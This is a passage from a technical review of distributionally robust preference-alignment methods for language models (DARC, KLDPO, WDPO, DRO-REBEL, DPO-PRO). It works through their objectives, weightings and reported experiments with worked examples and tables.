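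The improvement was greatest where raters disagreed most. Zou and colleagues sorted the prompts into fifths by disagreement over the best-of-K response and report a mean gain of 0.13 points in the lowest fifth and 1.04 in the highest. Scores were tied on 301 of the 500 prompts, presumably because both rules often chose the same response, so the average gain on the other 199 was about 1.3 points. The sorting may exaggerate the pattern, because one unusually low rating both increases the measured disagreement and lowers the best-of-K score.

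These figures warrant some caution because the paper attributes the ratings to MT-Bench, whose 80 two-turn questions are too few to supply 500 prompts. A second table, which compares absolute ratings with pairwise choices, also puts the mean gain of DARC-ε at only 0.13 points overall and 0.35 on the most disputed fifth. Zou and colleagues don't explain why the tables differ. Both show a gain, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four.

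The choice of raters may also have hidden some disagreement. Zou and colleagues recruited people with diverse backgrounds, trained them on a shared rubric, and excluded those whose scores on test items differed too often from the researchers' own. The paper gives the example of differing by more than one point on over a fifth of the items. This rule removes careless raters, but it could also remove people who consistently hold unusual views, whom a robust objective is meant to protect.

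### Why the human mean rises

DARC-ε raises the mean even though it doesn't maximise it. If the selection scores were the true ratings of all users, best-of-K would have the highest mean by definition, and caution could only lower it. The results with a reward model follow this pattern. The table shows the mean reward and the standard deviation across rewordings for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of test instructions.

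| Model and benchmark | Mean, best-of-K | Mean, DARC-ε | Std. dev., best-of-K | Std. dev., DARC-ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 4.46 | 6.50 | 5.29 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.46 | 5.60 |
| Qwen, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

DARC-ε lowered the mean reward by 0.07 to 0.14 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.14 means the best-of-K response would beat the DARC-ε response in about 53% of comparisons, so the reduction is small. The standard deviation also fell, as expected, because the rule selects for low spread.

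The human mean must therefore have risen because best-of-K was selecting on faulty scores. Zou and colleagues describe using one set of raters to score responses for selection and another to evaluate the result. With so few raters per response, chance alone would make the top-scoring response somewhat overrated. However, a later table reports identical human results for a version of DARC-ε that selects by the reward model's scores on rewordings, which suggests that the main study used those scores too.

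The Best-of-Poisson result also supports this. The method ignores disagreement and has fewer candidates to choose from, yet it raised the human mean to 7.79, almost as high as the entropic rule did. Discarding candidates at random should not help if the scores are unbiased estimates of what people like, but it can help if a reward model overrates certain responses, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them. Responses whose scores depend on their exact wording may well be overrated in this way, and DARC penalises them.

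On this reading, the human study is good evidence that caution protects against a reward model's mistakes, but weak evidence that it protects against a wrong mix of raters. Tests on models trained with two DPO variants that allow for mislabelled pairs fit this reading. DARC-ε raised the human mean from 7.80 to 8.03 for one variant and barely changed it for the other (8.17 to 8.15). The score on the worst 10% of prompts rose for both, by 0.30 and 0.40 points.

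More cautious rules did not always do better. With nine equally weighted scores and λ = 1, the entropic value can be at most 2.2 points above the lowest score. Llama's scores had an average standard deviation of more than 5, so the entropic rule was close to choosing by the worst rewording alone. In a further test with Qwen2.5-14B, Zou and colleagues compared the entropic rule with one that uses CVaR at 10%, which for so few scores is the lowest score. The CVaR rule lowered the mean reward from 6.31 to 5.73 and raised the reward on the worst 10% of prompts only from 5.11 to 5.16. The entropic rule reached 5.92 and 5.38, and DARC-ε did better on both measures, with 6.18 and 5.51.

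### Rewordings as a substitute for raters

When the uncertainty set is built from rewordings, the opponent reweights versions of one response, all scored by the same reward model, instead of reweighting people. This can stand in for robustness to the annotator mix only if the responses with unstable scores are also the ones people disagree about.

Zou and colleagues checked this on the best-of-K responses. Across prompts, the Spearman correlation between the two kinds of spread was 0.65 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.70), and it fell to 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and response length. Kendall's correlation was 0.31, so for two prompts picked at random, the substitute was higher for the more disputed one about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the top 100 by the substitute, compared with 20 expected by chance. The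 substitute is therefore useful for finding prompts that need human ratings, which is how Zou and colleagues describe it, but it does not measure how much people disagree.

Some of the errors are harmless. Raters agreed almost perfectly on a correct answer to a simple riddle about overtaking in a race, but the reward model's score for it changed a lot with the wording. In other cases the score stayed stable while raters disagreed, often because an answer broke off early or contained doubtful code. The most relevant failure involved a request to turn famous paintings into activities for children. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0, apparently because of differences in taste, but rewording hardly changed the score.

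Zou and colleagues added rewordings that removed flattery, padding and rigid formatting, which reward models tend to overvalue. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.67 overall, and from 0.46 to 0.57 on prompts chosen to expose such biases. With these rewordings, DARC-ε had a slightly lower human mean (7.96 instead of 8.08) and a slightly higher score on the worst 10% of prompts (7.71 instead of 7.62).

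If the reward model has averaged away a minority's dislike of a response, rewording cannot recover that dislike. The response can score well in every version, and all three rules would then treat it as safe.

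## KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO

DARC leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among its responses. A developer can also train the model against a worst-case shift in the preference data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) introduces two versions of DPO that do this. KLDPO measures possible shifts in the data by KL divergence, and WDPO measures them by Wasserstein distance. Neither needs group labels or a separate reward model. Both take the worst case over individual comparisons rather than groups of users, so they guard against a high loss on some kinds of comparison and protect groups only indirectly.

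### A ball around the preference data

Write z for one record in the dataset, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that the annotator chose. The policy's margin m(z) is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, so the loss on this record is ℓ(z) = −log σ(m(z)). The margin equals β times the amount by which the policy has raised the log odds of y_w over y_l, compared with the reference policy. Let P₀ be the distribution that produced the records. It combines the prompts that people write, the responses that a model generates and the choices that annotators make. The robust objective is

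min over π of max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ ℓ(z) ]

The permitted distributions form a ball of radius ρ around P₀, and setting ρ to zero recovers ordinary DPO. The opponent can change the prompts, the response pairs and the preference labels, for example by raising the share of medical questions or by reversing people's choices between the same two responses.

For a single pair, this protection has the same effect as training on a weaker preference. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response 1, and only this share can change. A KL ball of radius 0.05 allows the share to fall to about 66.5%. That is the worst permitted case for any policy that clearly favours response 1, so the worst-case loss is lowest when the policy also predicts 66.5%. The implied reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.69, and the policy's log odds move half as far from those of the reference policy. At a radius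 of about 0.22, the ball includes an even split, and training no longer moves the policy on this pair.

With many pairs the opponent must divide its budget among them, but the effect is similar. Robust DPO makes the policy less certain about contested choices. It does not compare how satisfied different groups are, and it does not look for a response that more of them would like. (DPO-PRO, a later variant, lets the opponent change only the labels.)

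### KLDPO: more weight on badly predicted pairs

The practical version of KLDPO repeats three steps for each batch of comparisons:

1. Compute the DPO loss ℓ_i of every pair in the batch.
2. Give pair i a weight proportional to exp((ℓ_i − mean loss)/τ), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses.

The exponential weights are derived the same way as the rater weights in DARC, with high losses in place of low rewards. The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. The table gives an example with a batch of four pairs whose mean loss is 0.7.

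| Pair | Loss | Weight in DPO | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 21% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 25% | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 25% | 36% | 72% |
| Weighted loss | | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| KL divergence from equal weights | | 0 | 0.034 | 0.51 |

At τ = 0.5, for example, the four exponentials are 0.37, 0.55, 1 and 4.95. They sum to 6.87, so the fourth pair gets 4.95/6.87, or 72% of the weight. A loss of 1.5 means the policy gave the annotator's choice a probability of only 22%. Subtracting the mean loss doesn't change the weights, because it divides all four exponentials by the same number before the rescaling.

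In the third step, the developer should treat the weights as constants when differentiating the loss. This gives the exact gradient of the robust loss because the weights are already the worst case, so a small change in them has no first-order effect. If the software also differentiated the weights, the first three pairs would get slightly negative weights in the gradient at τ = 0.5, and training would make the policy predict them worse. The published algorithm omits this detail.

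A developer who fixes τ no longer controls the radius. Xu and colleagues prove that the exact worst case for a radius ρ has weights of the same exponential form, but with τ set so that the weights' KL divergence from the data equals ρ. This τ changes during training. If all four losses in the example fell by half, the weights at τ = 0.5 would become more even, and their divergence from equal weights would drop from 0.51 to 0.14. Keeping it at 0.51 would require lowering τ to 0.25. A constant τ therefore gives less protection as the losses move closer together. Fixing τ also saves little computation, because finding the right value takes only a one-dimensional search using losses the software has already computed.

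The effect of a given τ also depends on the scale of the losses, and hence on β. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their LLaMA experiments. A pair on which the policy's log odds have moved by 10 then has a margin of only 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, compared with 0.693 for a pair on which the policy has not moved. At τ = 0.05, the unmoved pair gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. At τ = 0.005, which they also used, it gets about 17,000 times the weight. Such a small τ could put nearly all the weight on a few of the 128 pairs in a batch, although the concentration depends on how much the losses vary.

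### WDPO: a penalty on the gradient

The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the least amount of change needed to turn one into the other. The opponent in WDPO can therefore alter the records instead of reweighting them. It might reword a prompt, edit a response or flip a label, as long as the total change stays within the radius.

Finding the worst alteration of every record would be expensive, so WDPO relies on an approximation for small radii. Moving record i by a small vector δ_i changes its loss by about ∇ℓ_i · δ_i, where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the record. If the mean square length of the moves can be at most ρ², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a largest increase of

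ρ √( mean of ‖∇ℓ_i‖² )

and WDPO adds this term to the average DPO loss. The policy then has a reason to give similar predictions for similar texts.

The code departs from this formula in two ways. Tokens are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them, and Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. They also drop the square root and penalise each pair by c‖∇ℓ_i‖², where c is a constant, because each processor holds too few pairs to estimate the mean under the root reliably. They justify this as an upper bound, but it is one only when the mean square gradient exceeds 1. Without the square root, c is no longer a distance that can be compared with a shift in the population.

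A more basic problem is that the theorem behind the approximation applies when the radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. That rate suits sampling error, which shrinks equally fast, but not a gap between annotators and users, which does not shrink when the same annotators label more pairs.

Most importantly, WDPO's gradient penalty does not account for changes of label. When two groups of annotators disagree about a pair of responses, only the label differs. Flipping the label of a record with margin m raises its loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), an increase of exactly m. An opponent who could flip 5% of the labels would choose the pairs on which the policy is most confident, so a full Wasserstein worst case would discourage large margins. The gradient penalty has nearly the opposite effect. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m)∇m, which approaches zero as the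 margin grows, so the policy can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident about the training labels. WDPO is therefore better suited to changes in wording than to changes in the annotator population.

### From annotator mixes to data balls

A change in the annotator mix is one kind of shift in the data, and a KL ball covers it. Let P_g be the distribution of comparisons that group g produces, including its prompts. The training data then have the distribution Σ_g p_g P_g. If the shares change to q and each group behaves as before, the new distribution is Σ_g q_g P_g, and

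D_KL( Σ_g q_g P_g ‖ Σ_g p_g P_g ) ≤ D_KL( q ‖ p )

To prove this, we label each comparison with the group that made it. The two labelled distributions differ only in the groups' shares, so the divergence between them is D_KL(q ‖ p). By the chain rule for KL divergence, this is also the sum of the divergence between the unlabelled distributions and the average divergence between the two distributions of the label given the comparison. The second term is never negative, so the first can't exceed D_KL(q ‖ p). The first term equals D_KL(q ‖ p) if each comparison reveals which group made it.

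Suppose group A, with 80% of the annotators, prefers response 1 in 90% of cases, and group B, with 20%, prefers it in 30%. The population then prefers response 1 in 78% of cases. If the groups became equally large, this figure would fall to 60%. The KL divergence of the new group proportions from the original ones is 0.22, while the divergence of the new distribution of choices from the original one is 0.08.

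A developer can therefore turn a guess about how the mix of people will change into a radius for the data. When the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names rose from 37% to 52%, the later mix had a divergence of 0.046 from the earlier one. A ball of radius 0.046 around the earlier users' data would have covered that change whatever the two groups preferred, and without any record of who belonged to which group. This is an advantage over sets defined on the groups' shares, which need group labels. KLDPO loses this advantage in practice because it fixes τ instead of the radius.

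The data ball also contains many shifts that no population would produce. With the same radius of 0.046, the opponent can raise the weight on the hardest 1% of comparisons to about 5%. It might select the minority's answers on religion and the majority's on cookery, along with all the careless clicks. Even if users came from two groups, so that one number described every possible mix, the opponent could still choose a separate weight for each record. Training against these shifts makes the policy less certain about many choices to protect against combinations of preferences that nobody has.

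Careless clicks are a particular concern because a high loss can mean either that an annotator has unusual preferences or that the label is wrong. Wu and colleagues had already applied DRO to DPO to handle noise in Dr. DPO (2024). According to Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Dr. DPO has an adjustable parameter for the reliability of the pairs. Xu and colleagues note that it does not address distribution shift. Protecting against noise and protecting against shift conflict to some extent. KLDPO gives a badly predicted pair more weight, which helps if the annotator represents many future users but does harm if the label is a mistake. Reducing the weight of such pairs would limit the damage from mistakes but also discount a minority that answers consistently.

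Total variation distance, another measure of shift in the data, puts even more weight on the hardest pairs. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic used it in 2025 for robust versions of both RLHF and DPO. According to Sahu and Wells, that work makes both reward estimation and policy training robust, using Wasserstein sets as well as total variation sets. The bound on mixtures also holds for total variation, so moving 10 percentage points of share between groups moves at most 10 points of weight in the data.

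In the batch of four pairs, the worst such change moves 10 percentage points of weight from the first pair to the fourth, which raises the loss to 0.83. KLDPO at τ = 2 gives almost the same loss. In a large dataset, however, the total variation constraint would allow all 10 points to go to a single pair. With 10,000 pairs, this shift would require a KL radius of about 0.6, so a KL ball of moderate size excludes it.

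### What each distance counts as close

KL divergence compares the probabilities of each possible record and ignores how similar the records are to each other. It is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that the old one lacks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) illustrates this with a medical example of a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system sees a context, such as a patient's condition, and picks one action. Two hospitals' patients differ only in that one hospital has patients aged 55 where the other has patients aged 60. The KL divergence is infinite, even though the two populations need nearly the same treatment.

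In their second example, two new patient populations both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original. The first contains fewer high-risk patients than the original, while the second is about as difficult to treat as the original. The Wasserstein distance is 2.07 for the first and 1.42 for the second, so only the Wasserstein distance shows that the second is closer to the original.

The restriction to observed records matters for preference data because most pairs in the developer's finite dataset have only one label. KLDPO can reweight these records, but it can't add the opposite label to a pair or include a dialect that no prompt used. A Wasserstein opponent can include such records if they are near ones in the data. The KL restriction is less severe in theory, where P₀ gives every label some probability, so a KL ball around it could cover even a group that supplied no annotators, provided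 that the group's choices were not too different.

The two methods also respond differently to outliers. Shen and colleagues constructed a problem with 51 possible values, evenly spaced from 0 to 10, where the loss for each value is its square. They set the radius of each ball to the actual distance between the training sample and a test distribution, then moved the largest value from 10 to 12 without changing its probability in the sample. The table shows the worst-case average loss before and after the change.

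| Method | Largest value 10 | Largest value 12 |
|---|---|---|
| KL worst case | 49.84 | 53.07 |
| Wasserstein worst case | 43.36 | 43.72 |
| Actual average in the test distribution | 35.58 | 35.58 |

Both methods overestimated the actual cost, KL by about twice as much as Wasserstein. The outlier raised the KL worst case by 3.23 and the Wasserstein worst case by only 0.36. Under KL, the amount of the radius used by adding weight to a value depends only on that value's probability, so adding weight to an extreme cost raises the worst case more without using more of the radius. Under Wasserstein, the amount used also depends on how far the weight moves. Errors in the radius did not change the comparison. With radii 20% too large, the outlier raised the KL figure from 52.20 to 56.09 and the Wasserstein figure from 45.04 to 45.49.

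KLDPO has the same weakness. If the fourth pair in the earlier batch had a loss of 3 instead of 1.5, its weight at τ = 0.5 would be 98% instead of 72%. A single mislabeled pair could therefore determine most of the update if the model confidently predicts the opposite label.

The example favours the Wasserstein distance because the values lie on a line and similar values have similar costs. Text has no such obvious distance. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), Wasserstein distances stay informative when two distributions barely overlap, but this depends on a ground cost, the assumed cost of moving between any two points. The survey lists a badly chosen ground cost among the main reasons transport methods fail.

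WDPO uses distance between embeddings as its ground cost. That probably works for small changes of phrasing, but changing "safe" to "unsafe" may move the embedding only a short distance while reversing every annotator's choice. A developer who wanted to cover differences between annotators would also have to set the transport cost of a flipped label relative to that of a reworded prompt, and the data don't determine that ratio.

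A Wasserstein radius is easier to estimate than a KL radius. Shen and colleagues split their training data at random and measured the Wasserstein distance between the halves. The KL divergence between them would often be infinite, because one half usually contains records that the other lacks. A developer could instead split the data by annotator to measure how much the data change when different people do the labelling.

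### Tests with artificial preferences

Xu and colleagues tested both methods in three settings, all with preferences generated by reward models. No human groups took part, so the tests measure robustness to a change in a scoring formula.

The first setting used GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text for five emotions. The training preferences came from a score that weighted fear at 0.9 and anger at 0.1. Xu and colleagues evaluated the models with other weights, up to anger alone. In their graphs, DPO did best near the training weights and got worse as the weight on anger rose. WDPO and KLDPO were stable over the whole range and scored higher than DPO once the weights shifted. The same pattern appeared when they multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them.

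Because the fear and anger scores are added, a model's result moves in a straight line between the two as their weights change. The robust models therefore did well because they produced angrier text than the DPO model. Their training did not single out anger for protection, so this probably happened because they specialised less in fear. The weights also do not quite represent a mix of annotators. If 10% of annotators preferred angry text, the data would combine two sets of choices, whereas the experiment produced the choices of one person with mixed tastes.

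In the second setting, Xu and colleagues used LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities. They trained on three pairs of equally weighted qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated on correctness, helpfulness, coherence, honesty and the overall ArmoRM score. Depending on the pair, three to five of these measures were not used directly in training. In their charts, both robust methods score higher than DPO on all five measures for every pair.

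The robust models also beat DPO on correctness and helpfulness, which formed one of the pairs. A method that only protects against shifts should usually do slightly worse than DPO when nothing has shifted. The DPO baseline had probably overfitted or stopped far from its optimum, so part of the robust methods' advantage may come from better training in general.

In the third setting, they generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the responses with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of the OpenLLM Leaderboard. IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and MUSR tests reasoning over long stories. The other four cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and a range of hard tasks. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

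| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, WDPO (c = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, WDPO (c = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
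| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's largest gains were on IFEval and mathematics. On the 8B model, it raised IFEval from 0.62 to 0.75 and mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, while MUSR fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that fall came from questions about where story characters would look for an object, on which the score dropped from 0.40 to 0.26. WDPO made less difference on the 3B model. Xu and colleagues did not train it on the 8B model because it requires two gradient computations per step.

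These benchmarks have correct answers or checkable instructions, so they measure ability and give little evidence of whose preferences a model serves. A mathematics score of 0.03 suggests that DPO had damaged the 8B model. Further training did more damage, lowering its IFEval score from 0.62 after two epochs (passes through the data) to 0.53 after four. The published tables don't include the original models, so it is unclear whether KLDPO improved the 8B model or just preserved more of its existing ability. Preservation would fit the theory, because robust DPO should stay closer to the reference policy. Raising β keeps the model close more directly. A comparison with DPO at several values of β would show whether optimizing for the worst case has any further benefit, but all the LLaMA runs used 0.01.

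### How much data a robust policy needs

Xu and colleagues also bound the error from finite data. They assume log-linear policies, whose log probabilities are linear functions of known features up to a constant for each prompt. With n comparisons, the bound on the distance between the learned parameters and those that infinite data would give shrinks as n^(−1/4) for WDPO and KLDPO, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with the robust methods and 4 times as much with DPO.

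The slower rate comes from the method of proof. The difference between the robust loss on the sample and its true value shrinks as n^(−1/2). For a strongly convex loss, this difference bounds the squared parameter error, so the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The proof for DPO avoids this step by bounding the gradient directly. Xu and colleagues left open whether the robust methods could match DPO's faster rate.

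The result also requires every distribution in the ball to cover all directions in feature space. This limits the radius, because a large KL ball around a finite dataset includes distributions that put nearly all their weight on a single pair, which covers only one direction. For KLDPO, the constant in the bound grows exponentially as the lowest permitted temperature falls, so the guarantee is weakest for a very cautious developer.

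Sahu and Wells found a gap in this argument. The proof shows that the sample loss is close to the true loss for any policy fixed in advance, but then applies this result to a policy that was trained on the sample. A valid proof must bound the difference between the two losses for all policies at once, which makes the bound depend on the number of features d. Sahu and Wells supply the missing step for a related family of methods, DRO-REBEL, and recover the same dependence on the sample size n.

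DRO-REBEL is a robust version of REBEL, an algorithm that replaces DPO's classification of winners with a regression on rewards. In each round, the current policy π_t generates two responses to every prompt, a reward function r scores them, and training minimises

( (1/η) [ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x)) ] − [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] )²

where η is a step size. The robust versions take the worst case of this squared error over a KL, Wasserstein or χ² ball. Sahu and Wells prove that the parameter error then shrinks as √(d/n) for the KL and Wasserstein balls, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the rate of ordinary DPO. Their introduction also claims the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO, but their discussion and conclusion only conjecture it.

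They conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. This applies only to the rate at which training converges to the robust policy, not to the constants, which are still exponential for the KL ball. It also doesn't address how much average reward the robust policy loses.

The squared error also limits how well DRO-REBEL can handle differences between annotators. If the reward function is exact and the policy is flexible enough to match every reward difference, the error is zero on every pair, and reweighting the pairs changes nothing. The KL and χ² versions can therefore help when the policy can't fit all the pairs or the rewards are noisy, but not when the reward model has averaged away a group's preferences.

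The χ² version did best in their experiments. With a radius ρ, its worst-case loss is

min over t of t + √(1 + ρ) · √( mean of (ℓ_i − t)₊² )

so pairs with a loss below t get no weight, and above t the weight grows in proportion to ℓ_i − t. This makes the χ² version less sensitive to outliers than exponential weights are. However, Sahu and Wells print √(2ρ) where √(1 + ρ) belongs. For a radius below 0.5, their expression falls without limit as t decreases, so the search for t must have some lower bound that the formula does not show. The radius in their experiments may therefore not mean what it appears to.

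In a repeat of the emotion test, DPO and ordinary REBEL again got worse as the weights shifted. WDPO and KLDPO were modestly more robust, and the robust versions of REBEL were more robust still.

In a further test, Sahu and Wells trained LLaMA models on ArmoRM's scores and evaluated them on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, which the models had not been trained on. The table shows the percentage of HH-RLHF pairs on which training raised the probability of the response people chose relative to the one they rejected. The stated errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points.

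| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, χ² | 77.3 | 78.0 |

WDPO improved on DPO by 1.4 and 1.3 points and KLDPO by 2.0 and 2.5, gains not much larger than the stated errors. Switching from DPO to ordinary REBEL, which is not robust, brought a gain of about the same size. The χ² version of REBEL added another 3.5 and 3.0 points, the clearest sign that optimizing for the worst case helps when the preferences come from real people. The measure covers only whether a model ranks two existing responses as people did, not whether people would prefer the text it writes. HH-RLHF also pools its annotators, so the results do not show whether the extra points came from pairs on which nearly everyone agrees or from pairs that divide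 annotators.

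## Less pessimistic variants: uncertain labels only, and regret instead of reward

KLDPO and WDPO guard against many shifts in the data that no change of annotators would cause. DPO-PRO reduces this pessimism by considering only changes in how people choose between two responses, keeping the prompts and responses fixed. Another approach keeps a large uncertainty set but measures regret, the gap between a policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same population. Training then doesn't focus on a population merely because no policy could serve it well.

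### An opponent who can change only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers control the prompts and responses and that uncertainty about them shrinks as the dataset grows. Disagreement and mistakes among annotators persist however much data a developer collects. DPO-PRO therefore trusts every pair of responses and doubts only the preference between them. Let a be the estimated probability that an annotator prefers response 1. For each pair, the opponent may replace a with any probability a′ that satisfies

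(a′ − a)² / (a(1 − a)) ≤ ρ

The left side is the χ² divergence between the two choice probabilities. If the policy favours response 1, the opponent lowers the probability that response 1 is chosen to a − √(ρa(1 − a)), or to zero if that is negative. If the policy favours response 2, the opponent raises this probability to a + √(ρa(1 − a)), or to one if that exceeds one.

Let m be the policy's margin for response 1 over response 2. Flipping a label changes the loss by m, so the worst case has a closed form:

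−a log σ(m) − (1 − a) log σ(−m) + c|m|, where c = √(ρa(1 − a))

The opponent can't move a′ below 0 or above 1, so c is at most a when m is positive and at most 1 − a when m is negative. The first two terms are the ordinary DPO loss, and the third penalises confidence in either direction. This adds almost no computation to training and needs no approximation.

If every group of annotators labels the same kinds of pairs, the set also covers changes in the annotator mix. A change with a χ² divergence of at most ρ can't move any pair's preference probability further than the set allows, for the same reason that a KL ball around the data covers a KL ball around the mix. The rise in the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names has a divergence of 0.097, so a radius of 0.1 would cover it. A χ² ball of the same radius around the whole dataset also covers these changes, but it is larger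 than the label set because it allows many others. The label set doesn't protect against changes in which new users bring new prompts, as users who write in other languages do.

### Near-even and near-unanimous pairs

The table shows the effect of a radius of 0.1 on a single pair. The best margin is the one that minimises the loss, and a larger margin means a more confident policy.

| Annotators who prefer response 1 | Worst case for a policy that favours it | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
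|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44.5% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 80% | 67.4% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 95.9% | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 100% | 100% | no limit | no limit |

When 60% of annotators prefer response 1, the opponent can turn the majority against whichever response the policy favours, so the best margin is zero. The same applies to every pair where this share is between 35% and 65%. An ideal policy treats these pairs exactly as the reference model does.

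Kim and colleagues point out that the penalty shrinks near unanimity, which lets the policy be confident where people agree. The coefficient c does fall, from 0.158 for an even split to 0.031 at 99% agreement. But the penalty still lowers the best margin by more at 99% than at 80%, because log odds are very sensitive near certainty. The penalty disappears only at exactly 100%.

A pair with a single label counts as unanimous, so on such data DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label. Collecting several labels per pair only partly solves this. If only a group with a 3% share would reject a response, five randomly chosen annotators will agree about it 86% of the time, and the pair will get no protection. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a single label with a probability slightly below 1. This restores the penalty but gives contested and uncontested pairs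 the same coefficient.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to rankings of several responses. Their set contains every distribution over rankings within a total variation distance ρ of the observed ranking. The robust loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on that ranking plus ρ times the loss on the worst ranking, which lists the responses from lowest to highest score under the current policy and so can be found by sorting. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2 even for a single label. They report that the method largely preserves performance when the labels are clean and improves it when they are noisy.

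### Tests with flipped labels

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using preference probabilities from a reward model. They simulated noise by flipping each preference with a fixed probability. Their main robust baseline was Dr. DPO, which uses a KL set around whole records. They did not test KLDPO or WDPO. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

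| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The paper claims that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level on this measure, but DPO and Dr. DPO both did better than DPO-PRO when 30% of preferences were flipped. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO did best only at the 60% noise level.

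Flipping 60% of the preferences reverses the majority on every pair and leaves each probability between 40% and 60%. At ρ = 0.1, all of these pairs fall in the range where DPO-PRO's best margin is zero. The method probably did best at 60% because it ignored this misleading data. That is useful when labels are worthless, but it is not evidence of robustness to a different mix of annotators.

The second test came from public health, the application for which *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) introduced DPO-PRO. A language model had to write a reward function for deciding who receives live calls in a maternal health programme. GPT-4o-mini judged each training pair ten times to provide the preference probabilities. With no labels flipped, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8%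 and DPO-PRO 63.9%.

At face value, DPO-PRO scored 20 points lower than DPO on clean data and 19 points higher on noisy data. But DPO-PRO's win rate rose by 29 points when labels were flipped, which should not happen, so the results probably vary a lot between runs. One example shows the caution that the penalty is meant to produce. When asked to prefer young and elderly beneficiaries, the DPO model also gave a bonus for low income, but the DPO-PRO model did not.

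### Regret in the four-group example

The regret of policy π for a population with group shares q is

max over π′ of Σ_g q_g u_g(π′) − Σ_g q_g u_g(π)

For any fixed alternative π′, this gap is a weighted average of the groups' gaps, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the largest gap. If every mix is possible, the worst regret is therefore the regret of a single group. In the four-group example, the best available rewards are 10 for A, 7.5 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D.

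| Group | Regret of policy 1 | Regret of policy 2 | Regret of policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 0 |
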